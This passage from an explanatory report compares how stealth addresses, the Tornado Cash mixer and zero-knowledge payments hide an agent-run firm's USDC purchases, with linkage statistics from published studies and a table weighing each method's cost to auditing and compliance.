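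Stealth addresses alone would do little for the research firm, because they leave the payer visible. If the firm's sellers used them, an observer would have more trouble listing its suppliers. But none of the new addresses would be on the policy gate's list of ten recipients, so the gate would need to change. It could store each seller's published keys and compute the payment address itself.

### Mixers and zero-knowledge payments

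A mixer hides where money came from. *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes how Tornado Cash, the best-known mixer, works. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 ETH or 100 USDC, along with a commitment computed from a random secret. Later, the user submits a zero-knowledge proof that they know the secret behind one of the unspent deposits, without revealing which one. The contract then pays a new address. A relayer can submit the withdrawal and take its fee from the sum, so the new address needs no ETH beforehand.

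With n equal deposits in the pool and no other clues, an observer has a 1/n chance of picking the deposit behind a given withdrawal. Users often supply clues. *Tutela* (2022), which describes a tool for assessing privacy on Ethereum, classed 42,800 of 97,300 deposits as potentially compromised. Excluding those deposits reduced the number a user could hide among by an average of 37%.

Cristodaro and colleagues linked between 5.1% and 12.6% of withdrawals to deposits, depending on the blockchain, by finding reused addresses or direct transfers between the depositing and withdrawing addresses. They then matched each remaining deposit with the next withdrawal, which raised the totals to 34.7% on Ethereum and Polygon and 21.1% on BNB Smart Chain. These higher figures are less reliable because the next withdrawal in a busy pool may well belong to someone else, and the paper's statistical test covers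 the direct transfers but not the matches by timing.

If the firm used the 100 USDC pool, each withdrawal would cover four payments of 20 USDC after the relayer's fee, so 20 payments would need five withdrawals. The observer could link the four payments made from each withdrawal, which account for 30 of the 190 possible pairs, but would have no direct link between the groups or to the firm. This holds only if the firm never combines the amounts left over from different withdrawals.

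Zero-knowledge payment systems go further by hiding the transfers themselves. Allen and colleagues give the example of Zcash, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that hidden transactions are valid. While money stays inside such a system, an observer may be unable to see the payer, the recipient or the amount. Deposits and withdrawals can still be visible, so an observer may link them by timing and amount, as with a mixer. The more immediate obstacle for the firm is that a seller who accepts only USDC on Base can't receive such a payment.

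### Privacy and auditing

The firm has to explain its spending to its accountants, and perhaps to a bank or a regulator, even if it hides that spending from everyone else.

| Method | What it hides | What it assumes | Cost to auditing and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use addresses | That several payments share a payer | The vault never funds the addresses or receives money from them | Low, if the firm keeps a record of each address |
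| Stealth addresses | The recipient | The recipient never withdraws to a known address | Low, because the viewing key reveals payments received |
| Mixer | Which deposit paid for a withdrawal | Many other users, and no clues from timing or reused addresses | High, since others may refuse the money |
| Zero-knowledge payments | Often the payer, recipient and amount | Sound proofs, many users, and sellers who accept them | Depends on whether the system lets an auditor see selected payments |

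Stealth addresses work well for audits because the recipient can give an accountant the viewing key, which can be used to find every payment received but not to spend any of it. The accountant can also see future payments, so the recipient has to trust the accountant for as long as the key stays in use.

Mixers are the hardest to reconcile with compliance. A user can prove where a withdrawal came from by revealing the secret behind the deposit, but a seller who receives the money otherwise sees only that it came from a pool that criminals may also have used. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 and lifted the sanctions in 2025, so the legal risk can change while money is in the pool.

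AESP saves an encrypted tag for each single-use address. The tag records the agent, the policy and any agreement behind the payment. Wang says these records support compliance, but leaves country-specific rules to the systems that settle the payments.

The tags also matter when the firm checks the ledger for theft. Checking one address takes a single lookup, but to check 20, the firm first needs a complete list of them. If the list comes from the agent runtime, an intruder can leave out the addresses they have emptied, so the policy gate should keep the list where the runtime can't change it.
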